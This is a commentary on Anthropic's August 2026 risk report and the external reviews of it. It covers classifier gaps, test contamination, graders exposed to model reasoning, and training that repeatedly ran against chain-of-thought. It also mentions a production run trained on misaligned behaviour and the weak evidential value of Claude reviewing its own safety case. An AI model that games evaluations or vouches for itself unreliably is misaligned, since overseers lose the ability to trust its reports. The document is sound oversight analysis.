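According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Measuring a classifier's accuracy would not have revealed that gap, so a safety case needs evidence that a safeguard was running.

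The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Any specific error Claude finds in the argument is worth fixing, because people can check it. Claude's approval is much weaker evidence, since the argument is about whether Claude models are safe.

#### Keeping track of a judge's past

Anthropic has reported on how tests influenced training since its 2025 pilot risk report, which has an appendix on the effects of early alignment evaluations. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims little significant risk from contamination, where test material gets into the training data, or from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses the same two risks.

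Such a record is only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of its own training. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several complicating disclosures, including that graders were exposed to reasoning and that a production run trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* treats the repeated accidents as evidence that Anthropic's development processes aren't reliable enough. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Automatic logs of what each grader received would be better evidence than a policy that graders shouldn't see the reasoning.

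Outside reviewers can check some of this, but only if they have access to the records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the training logs to see which judges had stayed out of training. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR expects different terms for future reviews.
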